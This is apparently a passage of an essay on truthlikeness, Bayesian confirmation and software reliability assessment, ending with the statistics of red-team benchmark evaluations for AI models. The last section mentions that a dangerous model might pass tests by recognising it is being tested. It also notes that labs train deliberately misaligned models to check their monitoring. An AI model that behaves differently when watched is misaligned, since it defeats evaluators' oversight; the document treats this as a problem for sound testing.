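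The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The compatibility of the approaches* gives an argument for measuring a claim's distance from the truth by averaging the distances of the possibilities it allows. If all those possibilities are equally far from the truth, the claim should be that far from it too. Replacing one possibility with a nearer one should never move the claim farther from the truth. The size of the improvement should depend only on the two distances and the number of possibilities the claim allows. Only averaging satisfies all three conditions, provided that every possibility counts equally.

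But averaging can rank a stronger true claim below a weaker one. Suppose a system never fails. The true claim "it never fails or fails once in 100 uses" has an average likeness of 0.5. Adding a third possibility, one failure in 10,000 uses, weakens the claim but raises the average to 0.556, because that rate is close to the truth. Popper would have objected, since he held that the stronger of two true claims is always closer to the truth.

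An averaging measure that avoids this result must rank every falsehood no higher than the least truthlike truth. Sjoerd Zwart and Maarten Franssen went further in 2007, using Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting to argue that no genuine compromise between content and likeness is possible. But according to the encyclopedia, they defined the two approaches so narrowly that Popper's own definition does not count as a content approach and Tichý's average does not count as a likeness approach. Even so, the choice between Popper's principle and averaging is real, and anyone who wants to credit "never fails" with being nearly true has good reason to give up the principle.

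### Expected truthlikeness

Critics have argued that closeness to the truth is useless in practice. Someone who knows the truth doesn't need it, and someone who doesn't know the truth can't measure it. Niiniluoto's answer is to estimate it, as a tester estimates a coin's chance of heads from a series of tosses. The *expected truthlikeness* of claim A given evidence e is the average of how close A would be to the truth in each possible case, weighted by the probability of that case:

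Expected truthlikeness of A = sum over all cases i of (truthlikeness of A in case i) × P(case i | e)

In the running example, the cases are the four failure rates: zero, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. After 1,000 passes, their probabilities are 0.256, 0.462, 0.282 and 0.00004. With equal steps, the likeness of "never fails" at these rates is 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Its expected truthlikeness is therefore 0.256 × 1 + 0.462 × 2/3 + 0.282 × 1/3, or 0.658. For a claim that allows several rates, the table uses the average over those rates.

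| Claim | Probability after 1,000 passes | Expected truthlikeness before testing | After 1,000 passes | After 100,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1 in 10,000 | 0.462 | 0.600 | 0.821 | 0.667 |
| At most 1 in 10,000 | 0.718 | 0.467 | 0.739 | 0.833 |
| At most 1 in 1,000 | 0.99996 | 0.556 | 0.718 | 0.667 |
| Never fails | 0.256 | 0.333 | 0.658 | 0.99997 |
| At most 1 in 100 | 1 | 0.583 | 0.624 | 0.500 |

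After 1,000 passes, "exactly 1 in 10,000" has the highest expected truthlikeness of the claims, although it is more likely false than true. It ranks first because it lies in the middle. The system is better than this with probability 0.256 and worse with probability 0.282, and in either case the claim is almost certainly only one step off. "At most 1 in 100" is certain to be true but ranks last, because it allows every rate in the example.

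A claim can be close to the truth even when we know it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Expected Truthlikeness* gives the example of "there are seven planets", which is about as close to the truth as a wrong answer can be and closer than many claims we know to be true.

The tests reverse the ranking of the four claims by expected truthlikeness. Before any testing, the most modest claim ranks highest and "never fails" ranks lowest. After 100,000 passes, the claims rank in order from the boldest to the most modest. With these distances, "never fails" ranks first only after about 7,000 passes, when its probability rises above one half. But it already ranks above "at most 1 in 100" after 1,000 passes, which could not happen in a ranking by final probability.

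All these values depend on the priors. The more pessimistic assessor, who gave "at most 1 in 10,000" a prior of 0.05, gets a different order after the same 1,000 passes. "At most 1 in 1,000" ranks highest among the graded claims with 0.684, followed by "at most 1 in 100" with 0.653, "at most 1 in 10,000" with 0.579 and "never fails" with 0.441. For a simple class of claims, the encyclopedia shows that expected truthlikeness approaches actual truthlikeness in the long run, if every kind of thing that exists eventually turns up in the evidence. This long-run result is little help to an assessor who has to choose after 1,000 trials.

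Philosophers also disagree about whether closeness should count in judging the assessor's probabilities. The Brier score, a common measure of their accuracy, adds up the squared differences between the probability of each answer and its truth value (1 if true, 0 if false). If a system never fails, an assessor who was certain of a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 gets the same score as one who was certain of 1 in 100. James Joyce defended measures of this kind in 1998, arguing that a person with a nearly true belief will also hold more true beliefs about related matters. The encyclopedia gives the objection that any two complete but false answers have equally many true consequences and equally many false ones, as in the Tichý–Miller theorem. Mărginean (2026) defends a unified approach to truthlikeness and the accuracy of probabilities in *Epistemic Vindication, Truthlikeness and Credence*.

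### The ranking depends on the distance

Equal steps are only one way to measure the distance between failure rates. An engineer might use the difference between the rates, with likeness falling to zero at a difference of 0.01. Zero and 1 in 10,000 are then almost the same, and 1 in 100 is far from both. The engineer could also use ratios. Each positive rate in the example is ten times the next, so neighboring positive rates stay one step apart. But no number of tenfold reductions reaches zero, so zero is infinitely far from every positive rate, and its likeness to each is 0. This table keeps the probabilities after 1,000 passes and changes only the distances.

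| Claim | Equal steps | Difference between rates | Ratio of rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1 in 10,000 | 0.821 | 0.972 | 0.650 |
| At most 1 in 10,000 | 0.739 | 0.970 | 0.453 |
| At most 1 in 1,000 | 0.718 | 0.957 | 0.499 |
| Never fails | 0.658 | 0.967 | 0.256 |
| At most 1 in 100 | 0.624 | 0.726 | 0.460 |

If distance from the truth is measured by the difference between failure rates, "never fails" is nearer the truth than "at most 1 in 1,000", although the first claim is probably false and the second almost certainly true. If distance is measured by the ratio between the rates, "never fails" is by far the furthest from the truth, and even the empty claim "at most 1 in 100" is slightly nearer than "at most 1 in 10,000".

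The result also depends on the rule for combining distances. If the rates lie at equal steps but the assessor uses Niiniluoto's measure instead of the average, the expected distance from the truth is 1.03 steps for "never fails" and 1.27 for "at most 1 in 1,000", so the bold claim is again expected to be closer to the truth. Schurz and Weingartner regard this freedom in choosing the rule as the main defect of the likeness approach, because there seems to be no objective way to make the choice.

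Miller objected more generally that a claim's distance from the truth depends on the vocabulary used to state it. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. "Cold, rainy and windy" makes one mistake, and "cold, dry and still" makes three. Now call weather Minnesotan if it is either both hot and rainy or neither, and Arizonan if it is either both hot and windy or neither. In these terms the truth is "hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan". The first claim becomes "cold, not Minnesotan and not Arizonan", which makes three mistakes, and the second becomes "cold, Minnesotan and Arizonan", which makes only one. There is no logical reason to prefer either vocabulary, since "rainy" and "windy" can be defined from the new terms in the same way.

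Some defenders of the likeness approach reply that words like "hot" and "rainy" pick out genuine properties and the invented ones do not. Tichý replied that the two vocabularies don't express the same claims. Neither reply helps much with failure rates, because failures per use and uses per failure are both natural units. The gap between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 is ten times the gap between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 when measured in failures per use, but a tenth of it when measured in uses per failure. Niiniluoto has proposed new distances between probabilistic laws and a way to estimate from evidence how close such laws are to the truth. A safety assessor would still have to choose a distance and defend it, preferably before seeing which claim it places nearer the truth.

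### Overstated and understated danger

If each step between failure rates counts equally, the claim "exactly 1 in 10,000" has a truthlikeness of 2/3 whether the system never fails or fails once in 1,000 uses. Someone who relies on the claim expects about 100 failures in a million uses, but there would be none in the first case and about 1,000 in the second. Both errors get the same score, although only the second could lead to an accident that nobody had planned for.

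Using another distance from the table doesn't remove the problem. On all three, claiming a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 when the true rate is 1 in 1,000 is exactly as far from the truth as the reverse error. After 1,000 passes, "exactly 1 in 10,000" has the highest expected truthlikeness on each distance, but there is a 28% chance that the system fails more often than 1 in 10,000. The chance that it fails more often than the claim "at most 1 in 1,000" allows is 0.004%.

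An assessor could increase the distance when a claim understates the danger, but the result would no longer measure only closeness to the truth. Hempel suggested in 1960 that decision theory might show which hypotheses to accept, but he thought the values involved should be purely scientific and exclude the practical consequences of relying on a hypothesis. On his view, the injuries an error causes would be no reason to treat it as further from the truth.

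## Whether passed tests can support the claim that a system never fails

Suppose an assessor thinks every failure rate between 0 and 1 is equally probable and then sees the system pass 1,000 tests. The claim "never fails" then has a severity of zero and a probability of zero, but its corroboration on Popper's measure C is 0.998. The positions differ more on this claim than on any other graded claim. Software engineers have argued mostly about the probability, because it depends on whether the assessor gives a failure rate of exactly zero a positive prior before any test.

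### The prior on a failure rate of zero

A smooth prior, such as the uniform one, assigns zero probability to any exact failure rate, including a rate of zero, and no number of passed tests can raise a probability of zero. After enough passes, an assessor who starts with such a prior may be almost certain that the system fails less than once in a billion uses, but will still assign zero probability to the claim that it never fails.

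Now let p be a positive prior for a rate of exactly zero. Let L be the average probability of n passes if the system can fail, weighted by how probable the assessor thinks each positive rate is. Then

P(never fails given n passes) = p / (p + (1 − p) × L)

A system that can fail is never certain to pass, so each pass lowers L and raises the probability of "never fails", which approaches 1 as passes accumulate. How quickly it rises depends on how the assessor spreads the rest of the prior over possible failure rates.

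| Prior | Before testing | 1,000 passes | 10,000 passes | 100,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, nothing extra on zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 on zero, the rest uniform | 0.1 | 0.991 | 0.9991 | 0.9999 |
| The running example | 0.1 | 0.256 | 0.576 | 0.9999 |
| 0.1 on zero, 0.9 on 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 0.10001 | 0.1001 | 0.101 |

Passed tests make the claim that a system never fails more probable only by ruling out higher failure rates. In the last row, they rule out almost nothing, because a system that fails once in 10 million uses has a 99% chance of passing 100,000 tests. An error statistician can fairly say that the tests did not distinguish a perfect system from a nearly perfect one. A probabilist can accept this and still hold that a claim becomes more probable when most of its rivals are ruled out.

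Whether a failure probability of exactly zero deserves a positive prior depends on the kind of system. A coin's chance of heads is very unlikely to be exactly one half. Software, however, fails because of design faults, and the number of faults is a whole number that may be zero. Bertolino and Strigini therefore treat development as a first random step that produces either a perfect program or a faulty one. Zhao (2016), in *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, considers perfection possible for sufficiently simple software, though never certain. He distinguishes two probabilities of perfection, the share of perfect programs in some population and an assessor's confidence that one particular program is perfect.

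### How far testing alone can go

Unless we give some prior probability to a failure rate of exactly zero, a clean record supports only short forecasts. If we start from a uniform prior over the failure rate, then after n passed tests the probability that the next m uses will all be free of failures is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). This is about one half when m equals n, and it falls towards zero as m grows.

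*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives nearly the same result for software that runs continuously. If an observer with no prior knowledge sees the software run for some time without failing, there is a 50% chance that it will run at least that long again before its first failure. Civil aviation required fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. The observer would need to see a billion hours of failure-free running, or about 114,000 years, for the median time to failure to reach a billion hours. The requirement is not absurd, because even at that rate there is a probability of about 0.1 that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has such a failure in 30 years.

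Strong prior beliefs can make up for too little testing, but then the conclusion rests almost entirely on those beliefs. In one example, the target is a median time to failure of a million hours, and the testers can run the system for only a thousand. The observer essentially has to believe in the million-hour median before the testing starts.

Finding and fixing faults has diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini analysed failure data from a command and control system whose engineers repaired each fault as it appeared. By the 40th failure, the total running time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and by the 130th it was 70 times. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so later repairs remove faults that rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

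Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, deny having set a fixed limit on how low a failure rate testing can demonstrate, though readers often credit them with one, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They say the limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone can pay for. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible by then, but in a very long test, the main doubt is whether the equipment that runs the trials and checks the results is correct. Requirements had also become stricter: the protection system of a proposed British reactor was to fail at most once in a billion demands, a hundred times less often than the limit set for the Sizewell B reactor 20 years earlier. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, finds that testing can put an upper limit on the rate of unsafe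 failures, but in practice not one low enough for avionics.

### The statistical and perfectionist positions

Bertolino and Strigini describe two extreme views of how to justify relying on critical software. On the statistical view, engineers run the software under realistic conditions and infer a failure rate from the results. On the perfectionist view, they use good development practices, inspections, systematic testing and formal proof to try to gain confidence that the software contains no relevant defect. Neither view is safe to rely on alone, because many programs turn out to contain bugs even after rigorous checking, and the statistical estimate needs test inputs that match real use.

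Industry mostly follows the perfectionist view without admitting it. Standards for critical software prescribe ways of avoiding defects and require little or no statistical evidence. In Bertolino and Strigini's experience, the people who approve such software see an extra round of checking as making the absence of dangerous defects more likely, not as lowering a limit on the failure rate. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, build a theory of certification on this attitude. Of the four levels they list in the aviation standard DO-178C, the most critical has 71 objectives and the least critical has 26. They interpret the additional work as meant to increase confidence in the same property at every level, that the software is free of faults.

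The two views can be compared through a quantity that matters to both, the probability that the system gets through T uses without failing. It can do so in two ways, by being perfect or by being faulty and lucky:

P(no failure in T uses) = P(perfect) + P(faulty, but no failure in T uses)

The last term cannot be negative, so survival over any period is at least as probable as perfection.

At a failure rate of 1 in 10 million flights, the airliner type mentioned earlier has only a 0.698 probability of completing its 3.6 million flights without a failure. If engineers are 90% confident that it has no faults, that probability is at least 0.9. To reach 0.9 from a failure rate alone, they would need a rate of about 1 in 34 million, and testing that claim with a severity of 0.95 would take about 102 million flights without a failure.

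We can be confident that a system has no faults without knowing how unreliable it would be if it did have one. The Space Shuttle's software originally had a bug that caused a synchronisation error in more than one start-up in 100, and the Ariane 5 rocket's guidance system had a defect that was certain to cause the loss of the mission. A few realistic tests can reveal or rule out problems this severe, even when no feasible number of tests could show that the failure rate is low enough. Bertolino and Strigini therefore want evidence from realistic tests as well as evidence that the system has no faults. They write, in terms close to Popper's, that the only scientific way to build trust in the conjecture that a product is satisfactory is to submit it to multiple challenges.

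### The worst case after a clean record

To combine a clean test record with confidence that a system is fault-free, an assessor using Bayes' rule also needs a prior distribution over the possible failure rates above zero. In *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) doubt that experts can supply one. People judge probabilities well when they make many predictions and soon learn the outcomes, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. Experts in critical software see few products and rarely learn their true failure rates.

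In their method, the assessor supplies only p, the prior probability that the system is fault-free. The method then distributes the remaining probability, 1 − p, in the way that gives the most pessimistic forecast after n passes.

The worst distribution puts all of the remaining probability on a single failure rate. Suppose the assessor thinks that a faulty system is equally likely to be a good one, with a 0.9 chance of passing the tests, or a bad one, with a 0.1 chance. On average, a faulty system passes with probability 0.5. The probability that it passes the tests and then survives an equal number of real uses is (0.9² + 0.1²)/2, or 0.41. With a single failure rate that also gives a 0.5 chance of passing, that probability is only 0.5², or 0.25. Replacing the mixture with this single rate therefore leaves the probability of passing the tests unchanged but lowers the predicted chance of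 surviving future use. Strigini and Povyakalo prove that the same holds for any mixture and any number of future uses.

It remains to find the worst single rate, q. After n passes, the probability of m further uses without a failure is

R = (p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^(n + m)) / (p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^n)

If q is 0, the system never fails and R is 1. If q is 1, a single pass proves that the system is fault-free, so R is 1 again. The lowest value lies in between. When there are as many future uses as past ones, m equals n, and writing x for (1 − q)^n gives

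R = (p + (1 − p)x²) / (p + (1 − p)x)

Setting the slope of R to zero gives (1 − p)x² + 2px − p = 0. The positive solution is x = √p/(1 + √p), and at that point R equals 2x. The minimum is therefore

R = 2√p / (1 + √p)

With p = 0.5, √p is 0.707 and the minimum is 1.414/1.707, or 0.828. With p = 0.9, √p is 0.949 and the minimum is 1.897/1.949, or 0.974. If a carmaker believes its braking software has a 50% chance of being fault-free, and its cars then drive for a year without a braking failure, it can be at least 82.8% confident that they will drive another year without one, provided the fleet stays the same size.

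After 1,000 passes, the worst-case failure rate for p = 0.5 is about 1 in 1,135. A system with that rate would probably fail at least once in the next 1,000 uses, but it had a 41% chance of passing the tests. In the running example p is 0.1, and the method guarantees only a 0.48 probability of another 1,000 uses without failure. The assessor's figure was 0.778, so a large part of it comes from opinions about the failure rates above zero.

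The guaranteed chance of no future failures is higher when the system will face few demands compared with the tests it has passed. A protection system that has passed 1,000 tests and will face 100 demands in its lifetime has at least a 0.90 chance of handling them all, even if p is 0.1. As the number of future demands grows, the guarantee falls towards p. Rushby and colleagues found that if p is above 0.9, the guarantee stays well above p as long as past uses make up more than a tenth of all uses, past and future. If p is 0.9 and past uses make up exactly a tenth, the guarantee is about 0.93.

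An aircraft type may make 100 million flights or more, but perhaps only 1,000 before certification. Rushby and colleagues suggest that certifiers in effect require confidence only for the first six months or so, while the fleet is small. If nothing goes wrong, those flights count as evidence for the next period, when the fleet is larger, and so on. With this "bootstrapping", people rely on each forecast only for the period that the evidence covers reasonably well. It doesn't improve the forecast made at certification for the type's whole life, which stays close to p.

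### Pessimistic priors and optimistic conclusions

Strigini and Povyakalo warn that a prior that looks cautious before the tests may produce overconfidence after them. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 0.5 probability that the system has no faults and, if it has any, considers every failure rate equally probable. This seems very pessimistic, since a faulty system would fail in half its uses on average. But systems with such high failure rates would almost never pass 1,000 tests, so after a clean record the assessor is 99.9% sure that the system is fault-free. The probability of a failure in the next 1,000 uses is then 0.0005, compared with 0.172 in the worst case.

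The worst prior also depends on the question. The one that minimises the chance of surviving another n uses gives fault-freeness a posterior probability of √p, or 0.707 when p is 0.5. A cautious estimate of the probability that the system never fails is lower, because the worst prior for that claim puts the remaining probability on a failure rate so close to zero that the tests cannot distinguish it from zero. The posterior probability then stays at 0.5. An assessor who will commit only to p can be sure that the passes improved the forecast for a limited period, but not that they made "never fails" noticeably more probable.

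A single failure removes the guarantee. The probability that the system is free of faults drops to zero, and because the assessor has said nothing about failure rates above zero, the worst case is a system that nearly always fails. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this fragility an advantage. When a product reputed to be free of design faults fails, and a design fault may be the cause, people normally withdraw the product and look for the fault.

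An assessor who wants to keep making predictions after a failure has to state more beliefs beforehand. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solve the problem for any number of intervals of failure rates and treat the 2013 result as a special case. After a failure, the guarantee can be above zero only if the assessor had also given some probability to the system being very reliable but imperfect. Such methods, known as "conservative Bayesian inference", consider all the priors that fit the assessor's stated beliefs and use the least favourable one.

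To see how much more testing such caution requires, Salako and Muhammad took a uniform prior and kept only the probabilities it gives to failure rates below 1 in a million and below 1 in 10,000. An assessor who wants 99% confidence in the next 46 demands needs 4,602 demands without a failure under the full uniform prior, and 46,861 under the worst prior that agrees with it on those two probabilities. If one demand fails, the totals rise to 9,229 and 52,320.

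All these calculations assume that the tests are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, drop that assumption and find that further favourable results can eventually reduce an assessor's confidence. In some cases, a clean record even gives less confidence than a record with some failures. One reason is that failures may come in clusters. If a system fails once in 1,000 uses on average, but in bursts of ten, it has roughly a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 uses without a failure, compared with 37% if its failures were independent. A long clean run may therefore reflect clustering rather than a low failure rate.

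### What could justify the prior

The prior probability that a program has no faults must come from evidence other than the tests later used to update it. Bertolino and Strigini think a probability above 90% is plausible for a program that does something very simple, such as comparing a sensor reading with a threshold, if it has only a few lines of code and people have checked it thoroughly. Well-known word processors and large telephone switching programs have a negligible chance of being free of defects.

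A formal proof can also support the prior, particularly when it covers one kind of failure, such as two parts of a program each waiting forever for the other. But the proof may contain a mistake, and it applies to a mathematical description of the program, not to the physical computer in its real surroundings. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini expected that proofs might eventually give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but thought that no such problems existed yet. By 2011 the tools had improved, but they complained that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

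The developer's record is a third source. If a method has succeeded in all n of its previous uses, and every success rate was equally probable beforehand, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes give 0.9, and 98 give 0.99. Few developers have completed 98 comparable projects, and the formula assumes that the new project is like the old ones.

Rushby and colleagues propose asking the certifiers to consider 100 systems that met all of the standard's objectives for detailed requirements, and to estimate how many would ever fail because those requirements were wrong. They would compare the answers with how many such systems have been in use without ever failing in that way.

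### "Quasi-fault-freeness"

A further weakness of a developer's record is that nobody can know the earlier products were fault-free, only that they passed strict checks and ran for years without trouble. Strigini and Povyakalo therefore replace fault-freeness with "quasi-fault-freeness". The assessor assigns the probability p to some very low failure rate s, rather than to a rate of zero, and then looks for the worst case as before.

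The repair lowers the guarantees only slightly over short periods. It multiplies each one by (1 − s)^m, the probability that a quasi-fault-free system gets through the m future uses without failing. With p = 0.9, 1,000 passes, 1,000 future uses and a failure rate s of 1 in a million, the guarantee drops from 0.974 to 0.973.

The choice of s matters over long periods. For the airliner fleet's 3.6 million flights, the factor is 0.996 if s is 1 in a billion but 0.698 if s is 1 in 10 million. The forecast also loses the lower bound that fault-freeness gave it, because (1 − s)^m approaches zero as m grows. The engineer has replaced "never fails" with a very strong graded claim, which is easier to justify from past products and almost as useful if s is small enough to make failure very unlikely over the uses ahead.

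### Systems that learn from data

A trained neural network lacks the simplicity that makes it plausible for a threshold check to have no faults. *Safe AI* (2022) still suggests that assessors of AI systems could aim for a probability of perfection, based on extreme scrutiny of the development process and the code. But Salako and Zhao don't expect autonomous vehicle software to be free of faults if it relies on machine learning. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) takes the same view, so its calculation sets a lower limit above zero on the probability of a fatal event per mile.

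The worst-case method still works with such a limit, but it now supports modest claims. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) applies the method to an autonomous vehicle that moves to new driving conditions, starting from a prior confidence of 0.8 and a 0.9 probability that the new conditions are no worse than the old. After 200 clean scenarios in the new conditions, confidence is at least 0.844 without any earlier evidence and about 0.899 with 1,000 clean scenarios from the old conditions. More evidence from the old conditions would add very little.

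It can also be hard to tell whether a learned system passed a trial. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that allows or overrides each manoeuvre a vehicle's driving software proposes. If the monitor makes the car brake, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise, so engineers have to reconstruct it by simulation. In the paper's illustrative log of 50,000 decisions, the monitor intervenes needlessly twice and misses a danger twice. Those four errors refute the claim that it never fails, so the assessor can only work out how low an upper limit on the error rate the log supports. If the log records errors but not their kind, even an assessor who tries to use it cautiously may reach a dangerously optimistic answer.

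## Whether the tests could have exposed a false strong claim

A pass supports a claim only if the system might have failed the test had the claim been false. If the system was certain to pass whether or not the claim was true, the pass changes neither the claim's probability under Bayes' rule nor its expected truthlikeness, and the test's severity is zero on both Popper's and Mayo's measures. These positions score good tests differently, but under all of them a pass on this kind of test gives the claim no support.

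In many disputes over strong claims about AI models, a developer reports that a model produced nothing harmful in its tests, and a critic replies that a dangerous model would have passed them too. For example, the tests may have been too short to catch a rare failure, or the model may have recognised that it was being tested.

### How far a clean benchmark can shift belief

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from the research group of the security company APIsec, calculates how long a test has to be. In a red-team evaluation, testers try to make a model produce harmful output. The simplest kind uses a benchmark, a fixed list of prompts. Each prompt counts as an independent trial, and the harm rate is the share of prompts that produce harmful output.

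The calculation compares two hypotheses. On the first, the harm rate is some unacceptable figure p. On the second it is half of p, because a 50% reduction is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. The likelihood ratio divides the probability of n clean prompts on the first hypothesis by their probability on the second:

likelihood ratio = ((1 − p) / (1 − p/2))^n

AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, has 520 prompts. If p is 1 in 1,000, passing all of them has a likelihood ratio of 0.77. Someone who thought the two hypotheses equally probable beforehand would still give the worse one a probability of 0.44.

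The table shows how many clean prompts different conclusions need.

| What the clean run achieves | p = 1 in 100 | p = 1 in 1,000 | p = 1 in 10,000 | p = 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the odds on the higher rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Would happen less than 5% of the time at rate p | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Divides the odds by 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
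| Divides the odds by 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The last row can be checked with p at 1 in 100. Each clean prompt then multiplies the odds on the higher rate by 0.99/0.995, or 0.994975. The natural logarithm of 0.994975 is −0.0050378, and the logarithm of 1/100 is −4.6052. Dividing the second logarithm by the first gives 914.1, so the tester needs 915 prompts. If p is 1 in 10,000, each clean prompt multiplies the odds by about 0.99995, and the tester needs roughly a hundred times as many prompts. The 5% row repeats the numbers of passes that gave a severity of 0.95, because the question and the rates are the same.

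Kaur assumes that 100,000 independent prompts is the most anyone could feasibly run. A clean result on a benchmark of that size can't halve the odds if p is below about 1 in 72,000, and it can't divide them by 100 if p is below about 1 in 11,000. For harms rarer than that, Kaur advises laboratories to look for other evidence instead of asking for bigger benchmarks. Kaur doesn't say which harms these are, because nobody has good figures for the rarest categories.

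These numbers depend on which two hypotheses the tester compares. When the worse hypothesis is a harm rate of 1 in 100, dividing its odds by 100 takes 915 prompts if the better hypothesis says the model produces harm half as often, but 459 if it says the model never produces harm. The same record is therefore stronger evidence for the bolder claim against the same rival. As in the running example, though, the bold claim also has closer rivals, and the record is hardly any evidence against them.

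The preprint also argues that a clean run can be stronger evidence than a single harmful output. With 520 prompts, this happens when p is above about 1 in 750. At 1 in 100, a clean run provides 3.8 bits of evidence, where each bit doubles the odds, and a single harmful output provides 2.8. Both results favour the lower rate, because a tester would expect about five harmful outputs at 1 in 100. A clean run can be the stronger evidence only when the claim is modest, because one harmful output refutes "never".

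### What matters is whether dangerous models would fail

A test can be short if dangerous models usually fail it and acceptable ones usually don't. Let q₁ be the probability that a procedure exposes harm in a dangerous model, and q₀ the probability that it does so in an acceptable one. One clean run then gives

evidence in bits = log₂((1 − q₀) / (1 − q₁))

If q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1, a clean run multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable rather than dangerous by nine, which is 3.17 bits of evidence. The 520 clean prompts from AdvBench give 0.38 bits when the two harm rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, so matching the one run would take about 4,400 clean prompts. Kaur chose these probabilities for illustration and didn't measure them in any real procedure. The comparison still explains why Popper cared more about the severity of tests than about their number.

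Developers often report the attack success rate, which is how often a procedure gets harmful output from a model. That rate alone isn't enough to judge how much evidence a clean run provides. Suppose a procedure flags 90% of dangerous models but also 85% of acceptable ones, perhaps because its scoring rule counts harmless answers as harmful. Five clean runs then give 2.92 bits of evidence that a model is acceptable, which is less than one clean run of a procedure that flags the same share of dangerous models but only 10% of acceptable ones.

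Mayo's severity is the same for both procedures despite this difference. Either procedure exposes a dangerous model with probability 0.9, so after one clean run of either, the claim that the model is acceptable has a severity of 0.9. On Popper's measure, if the two hypotheses are equally probable beforehand, the severity of the test is 0.29 for the first procedure and 0.09 for the second. An error statistician could answer that a result must also agree with the claim, and that a pass hardly agrees with it when acceptable models pass only 15% of the time, as they do in the second procedure. That answer seems right, but it relies on Mayo's requirement of agreement, which the severity figure doesn't include.

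A stricter scoring rule can also make a benchmark more informative. If the scorers count borderline output as harm, the measured harm rate rises, so fewer prompts are needed to find a failure. This makes "never produces even borderline output" easier to test than "never produces seriously harmful output", even though it is the stronger claim. To conclude that serious harm is much rarer, a tester also needs to know how often borderline output accompanies it.

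To find q₁, testers need a *positive control*, a reference model known to have the dangerous capability or tendency. They run the procedure on it and measure how often it reveals the danger. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the resulting rate. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) includes such checks among the evidence for a developer's risk report and gives the example of Anthropic, which trains deliberately misaligned models to see whether its monitoring detects them.

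A few positive controls leave the detection rate uncertain. If a procedure exposes nine out of ten reference models, the 95% lower limit for its true rate is only 61%. At that rate, with q₀ still at 0.1, a clean run provides 1.2 bits of evidence instead of 3.2. The reference models must also resemble the model under test, and a model deliberately trained to misbehave may be easier to catch than one that learned to misbehave by itself. Estimating q₀ is even harder, because it requires models that the testers already know to be acceptable.

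### Trials that are not independent

If an expert makes a hundred attempts on a model, each guided by the last, they count as one trial. For a second trial, someone has to start again without using what the first trial revealed. Kaur thinks miscounting these attempts is the most likely way for evaluators to misuse the method in their own favour.

Results on fixed prompts can depend on each other too. Benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts count as about 153 independent ones.

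The correction is only approximate when a system passes every prompt, but it can err on the side of caution. Suppose the 520 prompts form 52 groups of ten, again with a correlation of 0.1. The correction counts them as 274 independent prompts. Under the beta-binomial, a standard model of correlated trials, a system with a harm rate of 1 in 100 has a 2.6% chance of passing all 520, about the same as its chance of passing 363 independent prompts. If all 520 were independent, the chance would be 0.5%.

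Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 shows how a report can leave unclear whether it is measuring prompts or responses. The testers collected five responses to each of 328 prompts, 1,640 in all. For four of the prompts, they judged the model's output more harmful than a standard refusal. That gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. But users receive individual responses, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful ones, so readers can't calculate the rate per response from it.

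### From test conditions to real use

More trials under the same conditions don't support a claim about other conditions. Suppose all harmful output comes from one kind of request, which is nearly absent from the tests but makes up almost all real use. The model could then pass nearly every test and fail in nearly all real use. To draw conclusions about real use, the tester needs a *linking assumption*, a premise that connects the failure rate in tests with the failure rate elsewhere. Without one, the tests support only the part of the wider claim that covers the test conditions.

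Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On a word-based measure of similarity, the benchmark prompts averaged 0.18 with each other but only 0.057 with the queries. This makes the benchmarks a poor guide to ordinary use. They may be a better guide to deliberate attacks, which their designers had in mind, but there is no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

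A developer can test a linking assumption by making forecasts and checking them after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Automated graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, first in these replies and later in real conversations with the released model. The study covered four releases and about 1.3 million conversations, and its forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates.

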